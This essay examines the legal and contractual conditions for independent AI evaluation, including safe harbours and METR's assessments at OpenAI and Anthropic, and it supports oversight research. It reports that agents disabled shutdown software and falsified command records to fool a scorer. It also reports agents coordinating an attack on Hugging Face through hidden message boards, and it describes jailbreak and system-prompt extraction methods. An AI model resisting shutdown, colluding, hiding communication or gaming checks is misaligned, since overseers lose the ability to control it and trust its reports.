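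Three uncertainties remain for evaluators. The first is what legally counts as a barrier to access. In a footnote to *Van Buren*, the Court declined to decide whether only technical barriers count or whether contract terms can too. *hiQ* is of limited help with hosted models because it concerned public web pages, and nearly all hosted models require an account.

In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the same appeals court held that a company acted without authorization when it kept using Facebook after Facebook had told it by letter to stop and blocked its IP address. An evaluator that opens a second account after a ban risks a similar ruling.

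Jailbreaks are the hardest to classify. If a jailbreak makes a model write something rude, the evaluator has obtained only newly generated text. If it reveals a hidden system prompt or another customer's data, a court might decide that the evaluator bypassed an access restriction. Longpre and colleagues note that the legal analysis of attacks on AI models is complicated, and no Supreme Court ruling settles it.

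Since 2022, the Justice Department has had a policy of not charging people for good-faith security research. The policy binds only federal prosecutors, so companies can still sue. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* that the policy does not necessarily apply to all AI research. For instance, testing whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to women isn't obviously security research.

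### Copyright law and jailbreaks

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Congress aimed it at people who broke the encryption on films and music, but a developer might argue that a chatbot's guardrails are such a measure. The developer could sue for $200 to $2,500 per act of circumvention. If a court counted each of 1,000 jailbreak prompts as a separate act, damages would total $200,000 to $2.5 million. Willful violations for commercial gain can also be crimes.

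Every three years, the Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions. In the 2024 round, researchers asked for one that would cover studies of bias and other faults in AI models. The Office recommended against it, and the Librarian of Congress refused it, mainly because the Office thought that researchers didn't need it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, whose Hacking Policy Council took part in the proceeding, explains that the Office considered three common techniques and found that none of them alone violates section 1201:

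- using prompts to get past a model's guardrails;
- opening a new account after a ban;
- getting around limits on how fast a user can send requests.

An evaluator threatened under section 1201 can cite the Copyright Office's reasoning. The evaluator is safer than it was before 2024, but less safe than it would be with an exemption, because a court could read the statute differently. The Office's view also does not cover contracts or the CFAA, so opening a new account after a ban may be lawful under section 1201 but still breach a contract or violate the CFAA. Breaking encryption to study a model for reasons other than security probably remains illegal. The next round of exemptions is due in October 2027.

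### Publishing the results

A trade secret is valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a developer would have to show that the evaluator acquired, used or disclosed such a secret improperly, for example through theft, bribery or a broken promise of confidentiality. It is hard to call a model's answers secret when any paying customer can get them. Reverse engineering is not in itself improper under the Act, although a developer could argue that it is improper if the evaluator has promised not to do it.

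Publishing a developer's hidden instructions is legally riskier than publishing test scores. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which makes an AI tool for doctors, sued its competitor Pathway Medical under trade secret law, the CFAA and section 1201. OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway had used crafted prompts to extract its system prompt. Large-scale copying also carries legal risk. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), an appeals court held that scraping millions of insurance quotes from a public website could be improper even though anyone could look up a single quote. The comparison with *Compulife* is weak for an evaluator that sends thousands of prompts to measure a failure rate, because it is not rebuilding the developer's product. The comparison would be stronger if the evaluator published all the answers in a form that others could use to train a copy.

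Leaked documents carry much more legal risk than test results. An evaluator that publishes a developer's incident log, knowing that an employee broke a confidentiality agreement to supply it, may be liable even though it never signed one.

In the United States, a developer that sues an evaluator for defamation over a safety report generally has to prove that the report made a false statement of fact and that the evaluator was at fault. If the developer is a public figure, as a famous AI company probably would be, it must prove that the evaluator knew the statement was false or seriously doubted that it was true.

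The Supreme Court applied this standard to a product test in *Bose v. Consumers Union* (1984). *Consumer Reports* had written in 1970 that instruments heard through a Bose loudspeaker seemed to wander "about the room". The trial judge found that the sound had moved only along the wall between the speakers, and ruled for Bose. The Supreme Court sided with the magazine because choosing an inaccurate phrase did not prove that the reviewers had lied. However, the magazine did not win until 14 years after the review appeared.

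Under English law, an evaluator sued for defamation normally has to prove that the damaging statement was true. A company can sue only if the statement caused it serious financial loss or was likely to. The law also provides a defence for publishing on a matter of public interest.

In either country, an evaluator should be able to produce its prompts, the full answers, the model version, the dates and settings, and its scoring rules. It should describe what it observed without attributing motives to the developer. Fangcun could defend its finding that DeepSeek's model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests by producing the transcripts. It would need different evidence to defend a claim that DeepSeek knew about the problem and released the model anyway.

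### The safe harbour proposal

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues argued for protecting this kind of work. They reviewed the policies of seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Some had safe harbours for people who reported security flaws such as unauthorized account access, but these mostly excluded jailbreaks, hate speech and other faults in the model's behaviour. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when enforcing their rules, and they found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

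"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" lists known account suspensions during public-interest research at four of the seven developers it examined: OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, suspended the most. It repeatedly suspended Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, after he showed that the generator reproduced images from films. He lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and Midjourney's blocks on payment cards and email addresses made it hard to return.

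This evidence is thin. The researchers withheld most details to protect people's anonymity, gave no count, and relied on conversations with colleagues who had gone ahead with such research. Leaving out people who were too worried to start may understate the deterrent effect. Those who did start reported choosing milder topics and sharing their findings only with friends. Much of the work focused on Meta's Llama models, partly because researchers could test a downloaded copy without the risk of losing an account.

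The proposal would protect testing through two safe harbours, but would not give researchers inside access. Under the legal safe harbour, the developer promises not to sue researchers who follow its disclosure policy, treats their work as authorized under the CFAA, and waives conflicting terms of use. Under the technical safe harbour, it promises to make reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts, offers an independent review of research proposals, and restores accounts it suspended by mistake. In return, researchers must report flaws promptly, avoid harming users, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

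### Who has adopted protections

In response to an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although Longpre and colleagues found the scope unclear. In its explanation of the proposal, the Knight First Amendment Institute noted that Cohere already allowed stress tests and adversarial attacks on its API but made no explicit legal promise. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal. Even so, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* concluded in February 2025 that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

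In January 2026, HackerOne published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that companies can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). Adopters promise not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, to grant limited exemptions from their terms, and to support researchers if others sue them over authorized work. The safe harbor covers only systems that the adopter owns or controls, so a company that builds a product on someone else's model can't authorize tests of that model. HackerOne's announcement listed Anthropic as a customer but did not name any company that had adopted the text.

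OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rely on their own programmes for outside testing. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI selects its outside red-teamers through applications and decides which projects they get, and that some work as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic asks researchers to do only the minimum needed to prove a vulnerability and to coordinate with it before they publish, and it still requires permission for jailbreaking. An evaluator can't rely on these programmes if the developer rejects its request to take part.

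Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, promise to give some independent evaluators free access to their riskiest released models. They also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, when those evaluators test in good faith and publish their findings. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the chapter, while Meta refused to sign the code. The protection applies to evaluators admitted under each company's criteria, so it does little for evaluators that no company has admitted.

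The legal protections that legislatures have passed mostly cover security research. Belgium in 2023 and Portugal in 2025 changed their laws so that people who look for security flaws and report them promptly can avoid punishment. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) observed that the United States Congress had encouraged companies to protect security research but had not done the same for AI safety research. American evaluators therefore still depend largely on companies' promises and on prosecutors' decisions not to bring charges.

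### The developers' reply

Developers have a serious reason to resist testing without permission, because a request for help with a nerve agent looks the same whether an evaluator or a terrorist sends it, and the answer is equally dangerous. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that the company based its new examples partly on misuse it had seen over the past year, including in weapons development. Being a researcher does not guarantee access either, as Tom's Guide reported in *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* (September 2026).

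Tests can also expose personal data. In 2023, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that telling ChatGPT to repeat one word forever eventually made it print passages from its training data, some of which contained people's contact details. They recovered more than 10,000 passages for about $200. They reported the problem to OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing, but someone else could have used the same method to collect addresses.

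The third worry is that users will copy a model by training their own models on its answers. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. OpenAI's *Security* page lists a post from 30 September 2026 about disrupting a similar campaign.

Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbour depends on conduct, which a court or reviewer can judge afterwards. Someone who builds a weapon, sells stolen data or ignores the disclosure policy gets no protection. This is convincing for the legal half of the proposal, because a promise not to sue honest researchers doesn't help a terrorist, who was never deterred by a breach-of-contract claim. Deciding who was honest is difficult, though, and a company with the final say can withdraw the protection whenever a finding embarrasses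 it. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* for security research handles disagreements better by referring both sides to common research practice.

The reply is weaker for the technical half. A developer has to decide within seconds whether to block a prompt, before anyone can judge the user's conduct. If it exempts researchers from its filters, an impostor who gets the exemption becomes more dangerous. Longpre and colleagues suggest two solutions. Universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for misuse of their access keys, much as the University of Michigan has managed outside access to Meta's social media data. Or the developer could keep its filters and suspensions but run a fair appeals process. Appeals add almost no risk, because the developer restores the account only after a review. But they are slow, so an evaluator with a week to test a new model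 might get its account back too late for the results to be useful.

Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a company could use vetting to approve a few friendly institutions and exclude its critics. A developer that refuses to deal with evaluators also has little reason to set up either system.

Personal data and copying are easier to handle by attaching conditions to a safe harbour. The proposed rules require researchers who come across private data to stop, report it and delete their copies. That would not have prevented the ChatGPT leak, but it limits what an honest researcher does after finding such data. A safe harbour can also keep the ban on training competing models, and the volume of queries helps to distinguish testing from copying. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials, about a five-hundredth of the exchanges that Anthropic counted in the copying campaigns.

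## What a developer's agreement gives an evaluator, and who sets its terms

In August 2026, Anthropic said in a public risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. METR, which had an agreement with the company, also read the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and the company added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. An outsider could not have learned this by prompting Claude, because the discrepancy was between the public and private versions of the report.

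This kind of access is the most a voluntary evaluator can hope to get from a non-member. A developer that promises it is obliged to provide it, but the promise comes with conditions that determine what the evaluator can find out and how much of that others will learn.

### The terms of an agreement

Outsiders seldom see these contracts. Some of the best public examples are the excerpts from OpenAI's agreements with outside testers in its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). One of those agreements requires its own terms to be kept confidential.

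The parties first have to agree on the scope, meaning the questions the evaluator may investigate and the models and dates those questions cover. They also have to agree on which systems the evaluator may use and which employees it may talk to. A narrow scope can spare a developer embarrassment even if the developer never refuses a request. By default, OpenAI gives testers models that it intends to release. When it thought an evaluation needed more, it has also given some testers other versions, such as ones that answer any request, however harmful.

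Duration covers both how long the access lasts and how long the evaluator must keep quiet. In one OpenAI excerpt, the duty of secrecy generally ends two years after the disclosure, though trade secrets stay protected for as long as they qualify. In another, confidential information includes unreleased models, their outputs and anything the tester produces by using them. This restriction depends on whether the model is public on the day the tester proposes to publish, so a tester who finds a serious fault a month before launch needs OpenAI's permission to tell anyone before then.

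Developers have good reason to want secrecy, because their secrets could leak from any evaluator they admit. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that METR used for public models and spent a substantial amount of its credits. In May, attackers probed its servers and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security.

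A right to approve publication gives a developer more control than a right to redact. Under OpenAI's excerpts, testers must submit their research for review and get written approval before publishing. OpenAI describes this as a check for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause doesn't limit the grounds on which OpenAI can refuse. Under the terms described in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

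OpenAI offers to pay all its outside testers, in money or free use of its models, and never makes payment depend on the results. Some testers decline the payment. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although it takes access and tokens from companies.

The published excerpts contain nothing about termination. A developer may rarely need a termination clause, because many assessments cover a single model, report or incident and end when the work is done. The developer can then end the relationship by not offering the evaluator another assessment.

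### AEF-1 and the letter on embedded evaluators

Developers and evaluators have each published views on what makes a good arrangement. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, says third-party assessments can, "where appropriate", confirm a company's safety claims, add independent methods and supplement the company's own expertise. In practice, this leaves each company to decide when an assessment is appropriate.

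The evaluators' counterpart is AEF-1, a standard promoted by the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that assess AI systems. The Forum presents it as an example of how to write down the conditions that make an evaluation credible. The early adopters it names are all evaluators: Transluce, METR and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. The standard binds a developer only if the developer accepts those terms in a contract. Until then, AEF-1 mainly helps evaluators negotiate, because those that have publicly adopted it can cite it as their reason for refusing weaker terms.

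The Forum went further in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September. The heads of five AI companies had just called for embedded evaluators, and more than 100 people, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the letter to set out what that should mean. They asked for five things:

1. Evaluators should be independent and keep full editorial control. Frontier AI companies should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to what they find.
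2. Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them explain where they disagree with each other and with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak directly to the company's board and publish their evidence, after a time-limited redaction process that protects only critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
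4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions. Evaluators need protection from retaliatory lawsuits and funding that will continue even if the company dislikes the results.
5. Evaluators should have access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees, including the systems, data, tools and offices that senior staff use for similar risk assessments, and candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff. Companies may make exceptions for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

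An evaluator can challenge a refusal simply by comparing its access with that of the company's employees. If the company's own risk team can search a database, the company has to explain why the evaluator can't. The comparison doesn't help when the company has locked out its own staff too.

Some of the signatories work for METR, Transluce or SecureBio, which would benefit from better terms. Everyone signed in a personal capacity, so the letter doesn't commit their employers to refusing worse terms.

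### The Frontier Risk Report

In its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which the Forum cites as an early use of AEF-1, METR assessed the risk that models from four developers would act outside human control. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that helped METR negotiate the agreements, lists the developers as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR technical access to models and non-public information about the models' capabilities, their alignment and the measures for controlling them. METR wrote a private report for each company as well as the public one.

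When several companies take part in an exercise, the evaluator depends less on any one of them, and no company is alone in having outsiders look for its faults. But the public can't read the private reports, so it can't tell how much blunter they were than what was published.

A developer that agrees to one assessment may not agree to the next. Meta let METR in for the pilot, but a few months later the planners of SAFA, the proposed industry standards body, expected Meta to stay out of their first round of evaluation. METR also lists Amazon among the companies with which it has piloted risk assessments, although Amazon didn't sign the White House accord. Taking part did not oblige either company to admit METR again. xAI has given METR access and tokens but was not one of the pilot's four participants.

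### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI agreed on 29 July 2026 to let outsiders investigate how its agents came to attack Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, working under contract to METR, started on OpenAI's premises that evening and planned to spend two days there. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August and two more in the middle of the month.

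The agreement covered seven questions, which METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists:

- which models took part, and whether OpenAI used them internally;
- what instructions they had;
- what they did, and in what order;
- how they reasoned;
- whether they hid their actions;
- whether they worked together;
- whether the test they were taking contributed to their behaviour.

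METR had proposed close equivalents of the first six questions in an earlier post, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The parties excluded the questions of whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. They also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its plans to fix the problem. OpenAI also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the unauthorised message boards that agents had used in training since May and a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The excluded questions are probably more important than the seven included ones for judging OpenAI's next model.

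Within those limits, the investigators still learned in detail how the agents worked together. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a hacking test in which each agent has to break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks found that they could leave one another messages in the system they installed software from. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

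METR found that the models seemed more interested in how the automatic scorer worked than in the test answers, which OpenAI had said they were after. The models had already worked out how to generate the flags, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify any model that had cheated. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check. In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, agents falsified the record of their own commands in small trials of a technique meant to fool the scorer. None of this would have been visible from outside OpenAI or from Hugging Face's server logs.

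The investigators could not query the main model, an internal research system that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The restriction may therefore have met the letter's standard of equality with employees, but it still prevented the investigators from rerunning the situation with, for example, no message board to find.

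How much they could learn depended on OpenAI's goodwill. For the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. For the third, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, found through a simple search for agents' use of the message board. METR estimates that the agents in this final set produced well over 95% of the board's activity in the period.

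Three people could not read all this in six days because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. The same model had accounted for about 5% of the attackers. METR found ordinary mistakes in the model's analysis. It noticed no lies but couldn't rule them out, and it could have checked more with more time. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident, including its causes in training, could take weeks or months.

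OpenAI allowed METR to publish 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The private report had more than 100, so METR paraphrased others. The public report also leaves out some context about how the main model was trained and used. METR said that, except where its report noted otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. OpenAI gave other feedback on the draft, and METR changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone.

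### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had much longer at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. It held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens.

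Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff received company hardware, office space and roughly the same use of internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analyses, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

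METR's report of 5 November shows how much difference the right to redact can make. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, that index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

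Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but said it was substantially uncertain about this.

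Readers can check only part of the reasoning. METR shared its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the report had led many people to expect advanced AI sooner. Because of the redactions, those people were relying largely on METR's judgment.

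Like other readers, a committee of the British Parliament has so far been unable to see the unredacted report. Its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November about the report and the redactions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not provide the unredacted report. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify and described it as a trade-off. Byrne (2026) wrote back the same day to ask for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that reasons for keeping material from the public do not justify keeping it from a parliamentary committee. METR has seen the evidence but presumably can't share it without breaking its agreement.

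The table compares both assessments with some of the conditions in the Forum's letter, which came out after the OpenAI investigation had finished.

| Condition in the letter | OpenAI, July–August 2026 | Anthropic, August–October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No payment that depends on findings | No fee; about $400,000 in API credits | No fee; free tokens |
| Several evaluators | METR, with one researcher from Redwood Research | METR for this assessment; Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture |
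| Redaction only to protect critical interests | OpenAI could redact almost any non-public information | Anthropic could redact any non-public information |
| Access like that of senior risk staff | Data on request, with no direct access to infrastructure data | Broad use of internal systems for six METR staff, announced in October |
| Direct conversations with staff | Nine researchers | About 15 interviews |

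Both arrangements fell furthest short on redaction. The letter's ban on other significant business could also be a problem for a consulting firm such as Accenture, if it helps clients adopt the models of the company it evaluates.

### Whether dependence softens findings

An evaluator needs inside access for its most valuable work, and the developer chooses whom to admit. An evaluator that wants to be invited back therefore has a reason to soften its findings, and it may do so without being asked if it expects the developer to prefer evaluators who embarrass it less. Refusing fees does not solve the problem, because access matters more than money to an organisation like METR.

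The best evidence that this happens comes from METR. In a footnote to the Hugging Face report, it acknowledged that its staff were conscious that they might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators in future, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. METR stood by its substantive claims, so by its own account the pressure affected only how it presented its findings. Readers can't check this because they haven't seen the earlier drafts.

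METR has nevertheless published criticism of a developer. In May 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR access for eleven weeks.

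METR disagreed with Anthropic again in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It attributed the decision to what it expected of future models and its overall rate of progress, not to what it had observed in current models.

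These reviews show that an evaluator that depends on its host can still criticise it. They are weak evidence against subtler influence, because Anthropic is only one company and may be unusually tolerant. The main finding also suited Anthropic in some ways, since White's letter links the speed of progress to the chief executive's call for companies to slow down. A harder test would be a finding that a company had hidden something damaging that it didn't want to discuss. If an evaluator softened or dropped such a finding, outsiders would probably never know.

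The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three colleagues published in November 2026, is the largest study of what happens after an evaluation. They collected 449 evaluation reports by governments, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, containing 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. They classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard. Of those, 179 met their criteria for significant risk, and companies gave no specific and proportionate public response to 154 of the 179 (86%).

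A company's action counted as a response only if the company documented a specific measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and credited the finding for it. Companies may have fixed some problems quietly or without giving credit, so the 86% figure measures missing public evidence and probably overstates how often they did nothing. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

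The study shows that evaluators publish many adverse findings, which again counts against the crude version of the argument. It can't show whether they toned any down, because it includes only what they published, and many of the evaluators may not have depended on the developers. To test for softening, researchers would need to compare what invited and uninvited evaluators conclude about the same models. The Belfer figures suggest another reason to doubt that developers often punish evaluators, since a company that can leave most findings unanswered in public has less need to stop anyone from making them.

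The letter's remedies would reduce evaluators' dependence on developers without removing it. With secure funding, an evaluator could keep operating after losing a developer's goodwill, but it would still lose its access. If a company lets in several evaluators, one can reveal that another was too lenient, but the company can also drop the harshest and still claim independent oversight. METR's right to report redactions is more modest, but it already works. Without it, readers of the November report might not have known that most of the best evidence was missing.

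### The dismissals at OpenAI

An embedded evaluator also depends on employees who are willing to talk to it. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

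The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public record does not show which account is right. The two could overlap, since an employee may have permission to talk to an evaluator and still disclose something that company policy forbids. This is a reason for an agreement to specify what staff may share, with whom and through which channels. The Forum asks for candid conversations with staff in its letter, but the letter's protection against retaliation covers only the evaluators. Whatever OpenAI's reasons were, an employee who reads about the dismissals may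 say less at the next interview, and METR would have no way of knowing what it had missed.

Developers can also cooperate with one evaluator and refuse another. In September 2026, while METR was working inside Anthropic, the company declined to submit its latest model for testing by a leading British AI safety institute, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. In the December letter, White nevertheless called Anthropic's work with the UK's AI Security Institute an important collaboration that the company wanted to continue. A non-member that agrees to an evaluation can give the evaluator access that no outside test could replace, but it sets the limits of that access and doesn't have to offer it for the next model.

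## Publicity, market pressure and membership benefits as substitutes for compulsion

Where no law requires it to, a developer will admit an evaluator only if it expects to gain more than it loses. Customers, journalists, insurers and standards bodies can all change what the developer expects to gain or lose, even without legal power over it.

### When joining pays

In a simple model, a developer joins an assessment scheme when

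*B* + *R* > *C* + *pL*

*B* is the benefit of membership, such as a seal of approval that customers value, and *R* is the harm to the developer from refusing, such as lost contracts and bad publicity. *C* is the cost of complying, *p* is the chance that the evaluators find a serious flaw, and *L* is the developer's loss if they do.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the benefits of joining and the losses from refusing add up to 40. Compliance costs 20, and a serious flaw would cost the developer another 100 if it joined. A developer with a 10% chance of a flaw expects joining to cost 20 + 10 = 30, which is less than 40, so it joins. One with a 50% chance expects joining to cost 20 + 50 = 70, so it refuses. The break-even point is a 20% chance.

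The riskiest developers are therefore the most likely to stay out. If half the developers in an industry each have a 10% chance of a flaw and the other half each have a 50% chance, the average is 30%. A scheme that attracts only the safer half will find flaws in 10% of its members, and anyone who takes those members as typical will underestimate the industry's flaw rate by a factor of three.

To attract the riskier developer, a scheme has to raise the left side above 70 or reduce the loss from a flaw to less than 40. Charnock and colleagues describe terms that would reduce the loss, such as giving the developer a limited time to correct errors and request redactions, or an exit clause. The evaluators could also publish only the developer's name and the purpose and dates of the review. The terms most likely to attract a risky developer also tell the public the least about it, and Charnock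 and colleagues warn that readers might take such a limited notice as evidence that the developer's practices were adequate.

Uninvited testing also changes the calculation, which has so far assumed that a developer can keep its flaw secret by refusing assessment. If outsiders have a 70% chance of finding the flaw without the developer's agreement, agreeing adds only 15 to the riskier developer's expected loss, instead of 50. Its total cost is then 35, and it joins. Evaluators who test open-weight models without permission may therefore make the models' developers more willing to sign agreements. This works only for flaws that outsiders can find in a released model, so it gives a developer no reason to open its incident logs.

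The model also leaves out that a risky developer may want an assessment to find the flaw before an attacker does. If an early repair were worth more than 60 to the riskier developer, it would join. But it could get the same benefit without joining, by hiring a consultant bound to confidentiality.

### Whether silence gives a developer away

Refusing may hurt a developer more as other developers join. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that buyers will treat a seller's silence as bad news, and that this will force nearly every seller to disclose.

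Suppose five developers' models deserve safety scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. Each developer knows its score and can prove it, but customers know only the range. If nobody discloses, customers assume each model scores the average, 50, so the developers with 90 and 70 gain by publishing. Customers then expect 30 from the remaining three, so the developer with 50 publishes. The average of the last two is 20, so the developer with 30 publishes too. Only the worst developer stays silent, and customers can work out its score. Economists call this process unravelling.

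Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, list eight assumptions behind the result. AI developers do not clearly satisfy any of them.

| Assumption | Does it hold for AI developers? |
|---|---|
| Quality has one clear dimension | No. A model can resist misuse well and still leak personal data. |
| Sellers know their own quality and buyers do not | Partly. Developers know more than outsiders, but cannot be sure that a model has no hidden objective. |
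| Disclosure costs nothing | No. Even a limited audit costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and secrets may leak. |
| Sellers do not react strategically to rivals | No. A few companies watch one another closely, and some make safety pledges conditional on what competitors do. |
| Buyers will pay for any improvement | Doubtful. Many choose a model for its abilities or price. |
| Buyers all want the same thing | No. A hospital needs different assurances from a hobbyist. |
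| Buyers draw correct conclusions from silence | Doubtful. Experiments suggest that many people are too trusting. |
| Buyers know how quality varies across the market | No. Outsiders rarely know how common a flaw is. |

Cost alone can stop the process partway. If disclosure costs each of the five developers the equivalent of 25 points, those with 90 and 70 still publish. The developer with 50 would gain only 20 points over the average of the remaining three, itself included, so it stays silent along with the two worst. Customers then can't tell a mediocre developer from a dangerous one. Dranove and Jin see a similar pattern among hospitals, where those with high rankings advertise them and average ones say nothing.

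Developers' ignorance about their own systems has a similar effect. A developer may stay silent because it has never run the relevant test, so one that ran the test and got a bad result can also stay silent and appear not to have run it. A rule that forces developers to publish every result could make this worse by giving them a reason to test less. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that limits its research on side effects because it would have to disclose what it found.

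They also report that a seller with good results today may fear having to publish worse ones later. An AI developer that accepts an assessment of one model invites questions if it refuses one for the next. Even the best company may prefer to stay silent about a finding that would frighten customers away from the whole industry, as cigarette makers did about the long-term harm of smoking.

The assumption about how buyers interpret silence matters most for evaluators, because they can influence that interpretation. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the assumption with a game in which one player chose whether to reveal private information to another. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the receiving players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

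Buyers of AI get little feedback of this kind, because a serious flaw may not be discovered until the model is obsolete, if at all. An article on the economics site VoxEU concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means. An evaluator can help by publishing a list of developers that refused to be assessed.

### Public scorecards

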